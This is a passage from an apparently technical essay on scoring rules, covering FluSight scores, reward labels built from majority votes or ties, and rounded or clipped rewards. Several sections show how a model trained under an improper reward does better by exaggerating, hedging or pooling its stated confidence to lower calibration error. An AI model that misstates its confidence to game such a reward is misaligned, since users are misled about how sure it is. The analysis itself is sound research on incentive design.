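Bracher strongly doubts that any team gamed the score on purpose, but suggests that tuning could lead a method to hedge without its developers noticing, because forecasters commonly tune their methods to do well on past data under the contest's score. Brooks and colleagues, for example, combined several forecasting methods into a weighted average. For each scoring rule, including the multibin score, they chose the weights that had scored best on past seasons. A weighted average of sensible forecasts is unlikely to develop rows of spikes, but it can still favour overconfident methods. Reinforcement learning is more flexible, and nothing would stop it from finding the spikes if the reward were a multibin score.

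### The case for a readable score

Nicholas Reich and colleagues had compared FluSight models using the multibin score, which they defended as a measure of "accuracy of practical significance". The score also had the advantage of changing little when the CDC revised its figures. In their reply, *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*, they accept that the score is improper and discuss how useful different scores are for public health.

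These benefits depend on honest forecasts. If the Los Alamos team had submitted the spiky versions, an official would have read the score as 83% accuracy within half a point, when the team's own forecasts supported 74%. Bracher proposed evaluating forecasts with a proper score, such as the ordinary log score, and also reporting a more readable measure for officials that teams wouldn't compete on.

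The CDC dropped credit for neighbouring bins from the 2019–20 season, a change that *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes to Bracher's letter and the reply. Because a log score of minus infinity would ruin a team's average, the organisers replaced any score below −10 with −10. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that this also makes the score improper. Suppose a forecaster believes a bin has probability ε. Reporting ε instead of zero lowers the score by about ε if any other bin occurs, because the other bins must each give up a little probability. If the bin does occur, the score is log ε instead of −10. Reporting ε therefore raises the expected score only if log ε is above about −9. A forecaster maximises the expected score by reporting zero for any bin with a probability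 below about 1 in 8,000, which is a much milder distortion than the multibin score caused.

### From bins to quantiles

During the COVID-19 pandemic, case and death counts varied so much between places and weeks that no single set of bins suited them all. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts for the United States, asked instead for 23 quantiles. A forecaster's 90% quantile is the value they think the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. The 23 quantiles were the median and the ends of eleven central intervals, whose chances of containing the outcome ranged from 10% to 98%.

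Bracher and colleagues explain how to score such reports. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is a loss with three parts:

- the width of the interval, u − l;
- (2/α)(l − y), if the outcome y is below l;
- (2/α)(y − u), if y is above u.

An 80% interval has α = 0.2 and a penalty rate of 2/α = 10. Raising the upper end u by a small amount h widens the interval, which adds h to the loss, but it lowers the penalty by 10h whenever the outcome is above the new upper end. The two effects balance on average when the outcome has a 10% chance of being above u, so the best upper end is the forecaster's true 90% quantile. By the same reasoning, the best lower end is the true 10% quantile. For the median, the loss is the absolute error, and its expected value is smallest when the outcome is equally likely to be on either side of the report.

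The weighted interval score combines these losses. It multiplies each interval score by α/2 and the absolute error of the median by 1/2, adds them up, and divides by the number of intervals plus one half. Each part has its lowest expected value at the forecaster's true quantiles, so the sum does too, and any other nonnegative weights would preserve this. The score does not depend on the shape of the distribution between the 23 reported quantiles, just as a log score on bins does not depend on the shape inside a bin. However, the organisers fix only the probability levels, and the forecaster may report any values for the quantiles. No report has to be rounded, so the boundary problems of a report grid do not arise.

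Unlike the ordinary log score, the weighted interval score gives a forecast credit for being close, without rewarding false certainty. With many evenly spaced intervals, it approaches the continuous ranked probability score. For ordered bins, that score is the sum of the Brier losses for predicting whether the outcome will be at or below each boundary. A forecast that is one bin out is wrong at only one boundary, and each Brier loss is proper. In the example with weeks 3, 4 and 5, the expected loss under this score is 0.444 for an honest forecast and 0.667 for false certainty about week 4.

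The weighted interval score also kept much of what the organisers had liked. When Bracher and colleagues averaged the scores of 26 models from the 2016–17 contest, the weighted interval results agreed closely with the multibin results, and more closely than with those of the ordinary log score. A few models with accurate central forecasts but overly thin tails did very badly under the log score and reasonably well under the other two. A score can therefore tolerate small errors without adding neighbouring probabilities together inside the logarithm, which is what caused the multibin score's trouble.

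FluSight returned in 2021–22 after a year's break, with hospital admissions as its main target and the weighted interval score as its measure (*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, 2024). *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten seasons of forecasts. It uses a log score for the older seasons and the weighted interval score, on log-transformed counts and relative to a baseline, for the newer ones.

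Taking logarithms of the admissions doesn't weaken the incentive to report truthfully, because logarithms preserve order, so the logarithm of a true quantile is still a true quantile. Bracher and colleagues recommend combining scores with sums or ordinary averages, which keep a proper score proper. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* describes comparing the geometric mean of each model's scores with that of a baseline model, and a geometric mean isn't guaranteed to keep the score proper. For example, if one report has a loss of 1 or 9 with equal chances and another always has a loss of 4, the second has the lower ordinary average (4 against 5), but the first has the lower geometric mean (3 against 4), so a team that wanted to rank well could gain from the riskier report.

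### Majority votes

A scoring rule can be strictly proper and still teach a model the wrong thing, if the labels it receives are not the outcomes that the designer has in mind. Suppose 70% of annotators would say that a reply is rude. The designer collects five independent opinions on each reply, records the majority view as 1 or 0, and trains a model under the Brier reward to report the probability that a reply is rude. The majority says yes if three, four or five annotators do, which has probability

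10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

The model's expected reward is highest when it reports 0.837. If it reports 0.7, it loses (0.837 − 0.7)², or about 0.019, on average. The log score and every other strictly proper score have the same optimum.

More annotators make the gap wider:

| Share of annotators who would say yes | One vote | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
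|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |

If a designer pays for eleven opinions on each reply but keeps only the majority vote, the trained model's scores will barely reflect disagreement among the raters. Training on the eleven opinions as separate labels, or on the share who said yes, would make 0.7 the optimal score for a reply that 70% of raters would say yes to. Testing the model's calibration on more majority labels would not expose the problem, because among replies it rates at 0.837, for example, the majority says yes 83.7% of the time.

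Whether 0.837 is an error depends on how the number is used. If a panel of five will decide what happens to each reply, 0.837 is the right forecast of their decision. If the question has a factual answer and annotators make independent mistakes, the majority label is usually more accurate than any one annotator's label. The model's output does harm when someone reads it as the share of people who would object.

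Converting the model's output back to a share of annotators is unreliable even if we know how many annotators voted. Suppose the model can't tell apart two equally common kinds of reply, one that 50% of annotators would find rude and one that 90% would. The average share is 70%. With five annotators, the majority label is 1 for 50% of the first kind and 99.1% of the second, so the model learns to report about 0.746. Using the table's five-vote column to convert this back gives a share of about 64%.

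### Ratings rounded to stars

The same thing happens with ratings, and the labels are most biased when raters agree closely. A model trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting the average label. Suppose every rater thinks an essay deserves 3.4 out of 5 but has to give whole stars. All the labels are 3, and the model learns to predict 3. If the raters' opinions vary around 3.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 31% of them round up to 4, and the model learns to predict 3.31. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the average label is almost exactly 3.4, because the rounding errors nearly cancel.

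A cut-off can change which response ranks higher. Suppose the designer turns four or more stars into a label of 1 and anything lower into 0. Every rater thinks one essay is worth 3.6 stars and rounds up to four, so its average label is 1. Another essay gets five stars from 80% of raters and one star from the rest, so its average rating is 4.2 but its average label is 0.8. A model that predicts these labels perfectly ranks the first essay higher, even though its average rating is lower.

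Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and the coarse label is then a grade such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, argue that common ways of using these grades have no model of how people assign them. In each method, the designer picks a number for every grade, and this number changes what the reward model learns:

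- *Soft labels* replace the outcome with a chosen probability, for instance 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.65 for the weakest grade. The reward model then learns a difference of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the strongest grade and 0.62 for the weakest, whatever annotators meant by the words.
- *Weights* make strong preferences count for more in the loss. Suppose 60% of annotators find response A slightly better (weight 1) and 40% find B significantly better (weight 3). The best predicted chance that people prefer A is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or one third, although most of them do prefer it.
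- *Margins*, which Meta used for its Llama 2 models, require the preferred response to win by a set amount. If 70% of annotators call A slightly better and 30% call B slightly better, an ordinary log score leads to a difference of 0.85. A margin of 1 raises it to 1.43, which corresponds to a preference of 81%.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists margins and soft labels as the existing ways to use such grades. Weights and margins might still produce a useful ranking, but differences in reward no longer correspond to the share of people who prefer each response.

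Afsharrad and colleagues use ordinal regression, an older statistical method that treats a grade as a range. Let s be the difference between two responses' rewards. A set of thresholds divides the possible values of s, plus some random variation, into one interval for each grade, including a middle interval for "about equal". If a grade's interval runs from a to b, its probability is

σ(b − s) − σ(a − s), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

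For example, with s = 1 and an interval from 0.5 to 1.5, the grade has a probability of 0.245. Training maximises the log probability of the annotator's chosen grade, adjusting the thresholds and rewards together. This is the ordinary log score on non-overlapping bins, so it is proper for the grades. The labels contain no finer detail about s, so any such detail comes from the assumed shape of the random variation.

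Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three base models on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, with seven grades each, and compared them with the three methods above on two benchmarks. The version with symmetric thresholds had the best average in seven of the twelve combinations, which is a respectable result but less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. On 448 held-out comparisons, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Fitting thresholds afterwards to reward models trained in the other ways gave at best 16.1% and 48.7%, so choosing numbers for the grades during training had lost information that later adjustment could not restore. They also shifted labels by one grade to imitate badly calibrated annotators. Even when they shifted every label, the average benchmark score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared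 with 0.843 for clean labels, because the thresholds could move to compensate.

In one test, the ordinal reward model made 35% fewer ranking errors than a plain one that used only which response won (282 against 433). When the models ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap between the two rewards was 0.50 for the ordinal model and 3.83 for the plain one. The paper calls this an 87% fall in the severity of errors, but part of the fall may come from a smaller reward scale. The ordinal method includes a penalty that keeps its thresholds, and so its rewards, small, and scaling down all the rewards shrinks every gap without changing any ranking.

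*WildReward* (2026) applies ordinal regression to user feedback from ordinary conversations, sorted into four levels. The method was attractive partly because it does not assume equal steps between levels. However, the final reward is the expected level on a scale from 1 to 4, which does assume equal steps. Moving a response from level 1 to 2 raises the reward as much as moving it from 3 to 4, even if users care much more about one of those changes.

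### Ties recorded as wins

Many preference datasets have no option for a tie, so annotators who see no difference between two responses must still pick a winner. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) analyzes the case where they pick at random. The chance that a response is recorded as the winner is then the chance that the annotator prefers it plus half the chance of a tie, and a reward model trained under the log score learns this sum.

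Their model of ties has a parameter θ, which is 1 if ties never happen and grows as they become more common. If the true difference in reward is D, the better response wins outright with probability e^D/(e^D + θ). With D = 1 and θ = 5, it wins 35% of the time, loses 7% and ties 58%. If labelers are forced to choose and break ties at random, half the ties are recorded as wins. The better response's recorded share of wins is then 35% + 29% = 64%, and the fitted difference in reward is log(0.64/0.36), or about 0.58, instead of 1. Random tie-breaking therefore makes a preference look weaker than it is, the opposite of what majority voting does.

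In general, the learned difference is

D + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^−D) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^−D)].

For a positive D, the second term is negative, and its size never exceeds log[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.96 when θ = 5. A difference of 5 therefore shrinks only to about 4.06, while very small differences shrink by 44%. The better response still gets the higher reward. But where training also penalises drift from the starting model, this shrinkage especially weakens the incentive for small improvements. The result also depends on annotators breaking ties at random. If they picked the longer answer instead, the reward model would learn to reward length.

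Liu and colleagues propose subtracting the bias during training, using an assumed value of θ. They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic using direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a very small model, accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 53.3% to 60.4% with θ = 5. A larger model trained with the correction won 56% of decided comparisons against one trained without it when judged by one language model, and 54% when judged by another.

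Ties probably don't explain these gains. When Liu and colleagues asked the same two judges which of the dataset's more than 160,000 pairs were equally good, one marked 847 (about 0.5%) and the other 3,553 (about 2%). They also cite estimates that put 84% of the pairs at reward differences between −0.6 and 2.94. With θ = 5, ties should occur at least 9% of the time for every pair in that range, even after allowing for shrinkage in the estimates. The judges may have been too strict about what counts as equal, and the paper had no human labels for ties to check them against. But the correction also works as a margin that varies from pair to pair, and a margin can improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to ties.

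## Rounding the reward itself

Even if a model can report any probability and the outcome is recorded correctly, incentives can fail when a scorer turns the exact score into a reward. The scorer might round the score to one decimal, impose a minimum, or give a single prize to the best forecaster. The first two replace a score s with φ(s), where φ is a function that never gives a higher score a lower reward. Such a function can still break truthful incentives because a forecaster maximises an average over two possible payoffs, and φ can change how much one counts relative to the other.

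### The equal-slope condition

Let S₁(q) be the score of a report q if the answer is right, and S₀(q) its score if the answer is wrong. At a belief of p, the expected reward after the transformation is

pφ(S₁(q)) + (1 − p)φ(S₀(q)).

At the honest report, q = p, the derivative with respect to q is

pS₁′(p)φ′(S₁(p)) + (1 − p)S₀′(p)φ′(S₀(p)).

Without φ′, the two terms would cancel, because the original score is proper. So (1 − p)S₀′(p) equals −pS₁′(p), and the derivative becomes

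pS₁′(p)[φ′(S₁(p)) − φ′(S₀(p))].

This is zero only if φ has the same slope at the two payoffs an honest report can earn. If the slopes differ, the model gains by moving its report away from its belief.

Suppose a designer pays the square root of the Brier reward. An honest report of 0.8 has a Brier reward of 0.96 if the answer is right and 0.36 if it is wrong. The square root has a slope of 0.51 at 0.96 and 0.83 at 0.36, so in expectation, lowering the report slightly gains more from wrong answers than it loses from right ones. The best report for a belief of 0.8 is about 0.74.

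People can apply such a transformation themselves through how they value money. If each extra pound matters less than the one before to a forecaster paid under the Brier reward, they do best to report a probability closer to 0.5 than the one they believe. *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* points out that proper scoring rules, as usually applied, are valid only for someone who maximises expected value, and shows how to correct them for other attitudes to risk.

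*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that leads to the same result. If a model that states confidence c earns f(c) when right and g(c) when wrong, honest reporting requires f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c. For a Brier reward transformed by φ, the two sides are −2 times the slopes of φ at the two payoffs, so those slopes must be equal.

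Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, go further and state that the only continuous transformations that keep a score strictly proper are multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant. That is too strong for yes-or-no events. The function log(1 − √(1 − s)) turns the Brier reward s into the log score, which is also strictly proper. This function is far from linear, but for any report q it has the same slope, 1/[2q(1 − q)], at both possible payoffs. Their argument works better for forecasts of a quantity such as rainfall, where one report can earn a range of payoffs and the slope has to be the same at all of them.

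Clipping breaks the condition because φ has a slope of one above the floor and zero below it. Rounding turns φ into a staircase, with a slope that is zero on each step and undefined at the jumps. At most beliefs the condition therefore holds trivially, because a tiny change to an honest report changes neither payoff. The incentives all come from the jumps, so we have to compare the steps to find the best report.

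A reward with finitely many levels can't be strictly proper, however the scorer rounds. It allows only finitely many pairs of payoffs, so many different beliefs must share a best report. Under Schervish's theorem, as set out by Gneiting and Raftery, a strictly proper score must put some weight on every interval of decision thresholds. With finitely many payoff pairs, the weight falls only on the thresholds where the best pair changes. A coarse reward can still be proper in the weaker sense, as the zero-one score is, but the rounded Brier reward is not.

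### The Brier reward to one decimal

Suppose the scorer rounds the Brier reward to the nearest tenth, with 0.75 becoming 0.8. There are eleven possible rewards, from 0 to 1. A report above 0.5 earns 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0 when the answer is right, and for each of these amounts some reports earn the most when it is wrong:

| Report | Payoff if right | Payoff if wrong | Expected reward at belief p | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.7 | At p = 0.9 |
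|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.613 to 0.670 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.3p | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 0.777 to 0.806 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.6p | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Every other report above 0.5 earns the same as one of these when right and less when wrong. For example, a report of 0.9 earns 1.0 when right and 0.2 when wrong, so a report of 0.8 is better unless the model is completely certain.

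All three rows in the table give an expected reward of 0.8 at a belief of 2/3. Below 2/3 the first row gives the highest expected reward, and above it the third does, so the middle row is never better than both of the others. By symmetry, the best report is exactly 0.5 for every belief between 1/3 and 2/3, about 0.78 to 0.80 for every higher belief, and about 0.20 to 0.22 for every lower one. If the model can report only tenths, it should use just three of its eleven options: 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

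When the reward is exact, a model with a belief of 0.7 has an expected reward of 0.79 for reporting 0.7 and 0.78 for reporting 0.8. When the reward is rounded, these become 0.78 and 0.82, so the model gains 0.04 by exaggerating, four times what it gained by being honest before. At a belief of 0.99, the same rounded reward makes the model understate its confidence by about 0.2, so a user who reads "80%" can't tell whether the model's belief is 0.7 or 0.99.

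The tie rule matters because a report of 0.5 has a Brier reward of exactly 0.75 whether the answer is right or wrong. Rounding half to even, a common convention in programming languages, also turns this into 0.8. If the scorer rounds ties down instead, the reward is 0.7, and 0.5 is never the best report, even for a model that gives its answer a 50% chance of being right. For that model, a report of 0.65 has an expected reward of 0.75, since the reward is 0.9 if the answer is right and 0.6 if it is wrong. Under this rule, the middle row of the table is the best choice for beliefs between 1/2 and 2/3.

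If rewards are always rounded down to a tenth, only a report of 1 can earn the full reward for a right answer, and it earns nothing for a wrong one. The next best option is a report of about 0.7, which earns 0.9 if the answer is right and 0.5 if it is wrong. The two reports have the same expected reward when the model's belief p satisfies p = 0.5 + 0.4p, which gives p = 5/6. A model that is 84% sure therefore earns more on average by reporting 1. Near the top of the scale, rounding down gives the model a reason to overstate its confidence, whereas rounding to the nearest tenth led the model to understate it.

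### How far the best report can move

Rounding the reward to two decimals causes a smaller distortion, though perhaps not as small as one would expect. A right answer earns 1.00 as soon as (1 − q)² is at most 0.005, which happens at a report of 0.929. A higher report only reduces the reward for a wrong answer. A model with a belief of 0.99 therefore does best to report about 0.93, which earns 1.00 if the answer is right and 0.14 if it is wrong, for an expected reward of 0.9914. An honest report of 0.99 earns 1.00 or 0.02, for an expected reward of 0.9902. Reporting 0.93 is best for every belief from 0.90 up to certainty.

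We can bound the error for any step h. Rounding to the nearest multiple of h changes each payoff by at most h/2, so it changes the expected reward of any report by at most h/2. The honest report keeps an expected reward of at least

1 − p(1 − p) − h/2,

while a report q can have at most

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² + h/2.

If q is the best report, the second amount can't be smaller than the first, so (q − p)² ≤ h. The best report therefore lies within √h of the belief. With a step of h = 0.01, the report can be off by up to 0.1.

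The square root appears because the expected Brier reward is nearly flat around the honest report. Misreporting by 0.1 lowers the expected reward by only 0.01, which a favourable pair of roundings can offset.

Rounding the reports with the same step has a much weaker effect. Under the Brier reward, it moves the best report by at most h/2, or 0.005 for a step of 0.01. More generally, Tan and colleagues show that for rewards like theirs, and under mild extra assumptions, the best report on a finite grid is one of the two grid values on either side of the belief. If the reward is rounded instead, the best report can be many grid points from the belief. To guarantee errors of no more than 0.05, a designer can either let the model report in tenths or round the reward in steps of 0.0025.

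These errors do occur. With rounding to the nearest step h, a model that is almost certain does best to report about 1 − √(h/2), which is 0.776 for a step of 0.1, 0.929 for 0.01 and 0.978 for 0.001. Making the step a hundred times finer reduces the error only tenfold. If the scorer always rounds up, the error at the top of the scale can get arbitrarily close to √h. These results assume that the scorer always rounds a given score the same way. Random rounding that preserves the average leaves every expected reward unchanged.

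### Floors under the log score

No training run can use the log score's penalty of minus infinity for a wrong report of certainty. One solution is to put a floor under the score. If the floor is −2, a report of certainty scores 0 when right and −2 when wrong, for an expected score of −2(1 − p), where p is the model's belief. At a belief of 0.75, the expected score is −0.50 for reporting certainty and −0.56 for reporting honestly. The two expected scores are equal at a belief of about 0.69. Above that, reporting certainty is best, so reports between 0.69 and 1 are never optimal.

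A lower floor does less damage. Suppose the floor is log ε for some small probability ε, and the model's belief is 1 − δ, with δ also small. Claiming certainty has an expected score of δ log ε. An honest report has (1 − δ) log(1 − δ) + δ log δ, which is approximately −δ + δ log δ. Certainty is better if

log ε > log δ − 1, that is, if δ < eε.

The floor affects only beliefs within about 2.7ε of certainty. With a floor of log 0.001, those are beliefs above about 0.997. For FluSight, whose floor is −10, the same formula gives a limit of about 1 in 8,000.

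Another solution is to clip the report before scoring it. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained language models with a log reward and describe moving any confidence outside the range from 0.001 to 0.999 to the nearer end of that range. A report of 1 then earns log 0.999 when right, slightly less than zero. This makes all the difference to the theory, because a claim of certainty now has the same payoffs as a report of 0.999. The rule stays proper, although it is no longer strictly so: it can't separate beliefs above 0.999 from each other. (The paper's printed formula doesn't do this for wrong answers, where a confidence of 1 would still give minus infinity, so presumably the code follows the description.)

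Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue that the effect of clipping is minor for a small enough ε. That is true if a model can report any probability, but theirs stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Under the unclipped log score, a model should say 10 only if it is completely certain. With clipping at 0.999, the formula for neighbouring reports puts the boundary between 9 and 10 at

log 100 / [log 100 + log(0.999/0.9)] = 0.978.

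Clipping thus lets a model that is 98% sure use the top mark, which is probably what a reader would want. A floor of log 0.001 on the score would have nearly the same effect on this scale, because both boundaries round to 0.978. The choice of ε matters a little, since an ε of one in a million would put the boundary at 0.991.

Floors can also break the truthful incentive in a Brier reward. Under the reward of Damani and colleagues, a wrong answer with confidence q earns −q². If a designer raises negative rewards to zero, every wrong answer earns zero, whatever its stated confidence. A right answer still earns the most at a confidence of 1, so the model does best by claiming certainty whenever it has any chance of being right.

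### Clipped rewards in Atari games

Reward clipping has been used for longer in training agents to act, where the question is whether the clipped reward still favours the intended behaviour. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play video games from the screen by estimating the future reward of each action. Because scores vary greatly between games, its developers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. This limited the size of the updates and let them use one learning rate for all seven games. They warned that clipping might hurt performance, since the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

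A later version of DQN clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, but after clipping it counted the same as eating a pellet. An agent trained this way maximises how often it scores, which can differ from maximising its total. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) proposed Pop-Art to remove the need for clipping. Pop-Art continually rescales the network's training targets to have a mean of about zero and a standard deviation of about one. Whenever the scale changes, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in actual points stay the same. Because Pop-Art only shifts and stretches the targets, the objective is still the true score.

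Van Hasselt and colleagues compared Pop-Art with reward clipping on 57 games. Pop-Art did at least as well on 32 of them, with a median improvement of 0.4% and a mean improvement of 34%, so overall performance was similar but scores on some games changed a lot. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored more. In *Time Pilot*, it learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level, but the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and ended up with the higher score. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to both agents giving little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away.

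Later results also suggest that clipping suited these games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 games. With Pop-Art, it reported a median of 110% of human performance using clipped rewards and 101% using unclipped rewards. Without Pop-Art, the median was about 60% with clipped rewards and close to zero with unclipped ones, so unclipped rewards were very hard to learn from unless their scale was controlled. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that collecting many rewards, regardless of their size, is a good strategy in many Atari games. Clipping did little harm there because the incentive it created mostly agreed with the intended one, and there is no reason to expect this elsewhere.

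According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), most agents that learned from unclipped Atari rewards by then used a curved function to squash their estimates of total future reward. The function keeps large values distinct from small ones and preserves the order of any two certain outcomes. If outcomes are random, however, the average of the squashed values generally differs from the squashed average, so the function can still change which gamble looks best.

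### Thresholds and prizes

A threshold reduces the reward to two levels. Suppose a designer pays 1 if the Brier reward is at least 0.7 and nothing otherwise. A report of 0.5 always has a Brier reward of 0.75, so it always earns the payment, and the model has no reason to report anything else. Rounding the Brier reward to whole points has the same result, since any report between 0.293 and 0.707 then earns 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. With a threshold of 0.9, a report of 0.5 earns nothing. The model has to report at least 0.684 to be paid for a right answer, or at most 0.316 to be paid for a wrong one. If it thinks its answer is 51% likely to be right, it does best to report at least 0.684.

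In a contest, the threshold is the best score among the other competitors. Organisers often prefer one large prize to many small payments because it attracts more attention and is easier to administer. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who care about both their proper score and beating a rival, and found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1.

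Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, illustrate this with two forecasters who give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the first thinks is 20% likely. If the first instead reports a probability above 0.9, they win if the event happens, which they think is 80% likely. GRPO with groups of two creates a similar contest between a model's samples.

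The best deviation is sometimes a small one rather than a move to an extreme. Suppose three people forecast a number that everyone knows is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest forecast wins. If all three honestly report the mean, 0.5, each has a one-third chance of winning. If one of them instead reports slightly less than 0.5, that person wins whenever the number falls below their report, which is almost half the time.

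Some contestants appear to think this way. In 2017 the data-science platform Kaggle ran a contest to predict college basketball tournament results, with prizes for the top five. Andrew Landgraf, who built the winning entry, said afterwards that he had modelled the games and the other competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize. This is one winner's account, but it shows that the incentive was strong enough for a capable forecaster to build a model around it.

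Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can't make honesty strictly best for everyone if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. The reason is the same as for a reward with finitely many levels. With one yes-or-no event and the rivals' reports held fixed, a forecaster's report can lead to only four results: winning whatever happens, never winning, winning only if the event happens, or winning only if it doesn't. Since there are infinitely many possible beliefs, honest reports of different beliefs must sometimes lead to the same result.

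Their solution is a lottery, which they call ELF. If there are n forecasters and Rᵢ is forecaster i's score under a strictly proper rule with values between 0 and 1, such as the Brier reward, that forecaster wins with probability

1/n + (1/n)(Rᵢ − average score of the others).

These probabilities are never negative and add up to 1. A forecaster's report affects only Rᵢ, and the chance of winning rises linearly with Rᵢ, so maximising that chance means maximising the expected score. In the example with two forecasters, the one who believes 0.8 has a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting honestly and a 49.4% chance by reporting 0.95. Attitudes to risk don't matter, because there is only one prize and everyone prefers a higher chance of getting it.

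Kilgour and Gerchak introduced the idea of measuring each forecaster against the average of the others in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, where they used it to set payments. The quantity in brackets is also the advantage of a sampled answer in RLOO. Witkowski and colleagues show that a more obvious lottery, in which each forecaster's chance of winning is their share of the total score, is not truthful. The total depends on the outcome, so dividing by it gives some outcomes more influence than others, much as dividing by the standard deviation does in GRPO.

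In exchange for truthfulness, ELF often rewards someone other than the best forecaster. With n forecasters, the best one is more likely to win than anyone else, but their chance is never more than 2/n, which is 2% in a field of 100. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no truthful contest that always favours the more accurate forecaster can pick that forecaster more often than ELF does. They also prove, under similar conditions, that no truthful contest can always favour the forecaster who is better under an unbounded score, such as the log score.

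With many events, they can do better by holding a separate ELF lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. If the events are independent, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 1 as the number of events grows. Honesty remains the best strategy as long as forecasters believe that the outcome of one event and people's forecasts for it give no information about the other events. That is plausible for unrelated questions but not for, say, the results of one election in fifty states. If all the events are copies of one another, adding events gives no more information about who is best. Witkowski and colleagues use this extreme case to prove that no contest can reliably find the best forecaster for every possible set of events.

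## Calibration measures that depend on bins

Under a calibration measure, the score for one forecast depends on the same forecaster's other forecasts, whereas the chance of winning a contest depends on other people's forecasts. Checking whether 70% of the answers given with confidence 0.7 are right requires many answers, and somebody has to decide which ones to group.

The original form of the expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers with exactly the same stated confidence. If a model seldom repeats a number, nearly every answer is then in a group of its own, so most people use the binned version. For n answers with reported confidences q and outcomes y,

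binned ECE = (1/n) × sum over bins of |sum over the bin's answers of (q − y)|.

Gaps of opposite sign cancel within a bin but add up across bins. An answer's bin depends on the confidence the model reports, so the model can influence which gaps cancel.

### A two-question example

Suppose a model answers two unrelated questions and believes that its answers are right with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. These confidences are in separate bins. The model can report them honestly, or report 0.5 for both answers and so put them in the same bin:

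| Outcome | Chance | Error if it reports 0.4 and 0.6 | Error if it reports 0.5 twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 24% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both wrong | 24% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the first right | 16% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Only the second right | 36% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Expected error | | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Reporting 0.5 for both answers halves the expected error to 0.24, and never increases the error, whichever answers turn out to be right. It also hides that the second answer is more likely to be right. The gain comes entirely from putting both reports in the same bin. With a single bin from 0 to 1, the honest reports would also have an expected error of 0.24. The Brier reward scores each answer separately, so honest reports still earn more in expectation, 0.76 compared with 0.75.

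### Pooling in larger samples

More data can increase an honest forecaster's disadvantage. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider n cases whose true probabilities are spread at random between 1/3 and 2/3, scored by the version of ECE that groups identical reports. Honest reports are all different, so each is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. The honest forecaster's error is therefore at least 1/3, and about 0.48 on average, however large n is. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 has only one group and an expected error of about 0.4/√n, which is 0.04 for 100 cases and 0.004 for 10,000. Even always reporting 0.55, which is miscalibrated, gives a much lower error than honest reporting.

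Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all of a forecaster's reports with their average never increases calibration error, whatever the outcomes. This holds for ECE, its binned variants and several smoother measures.

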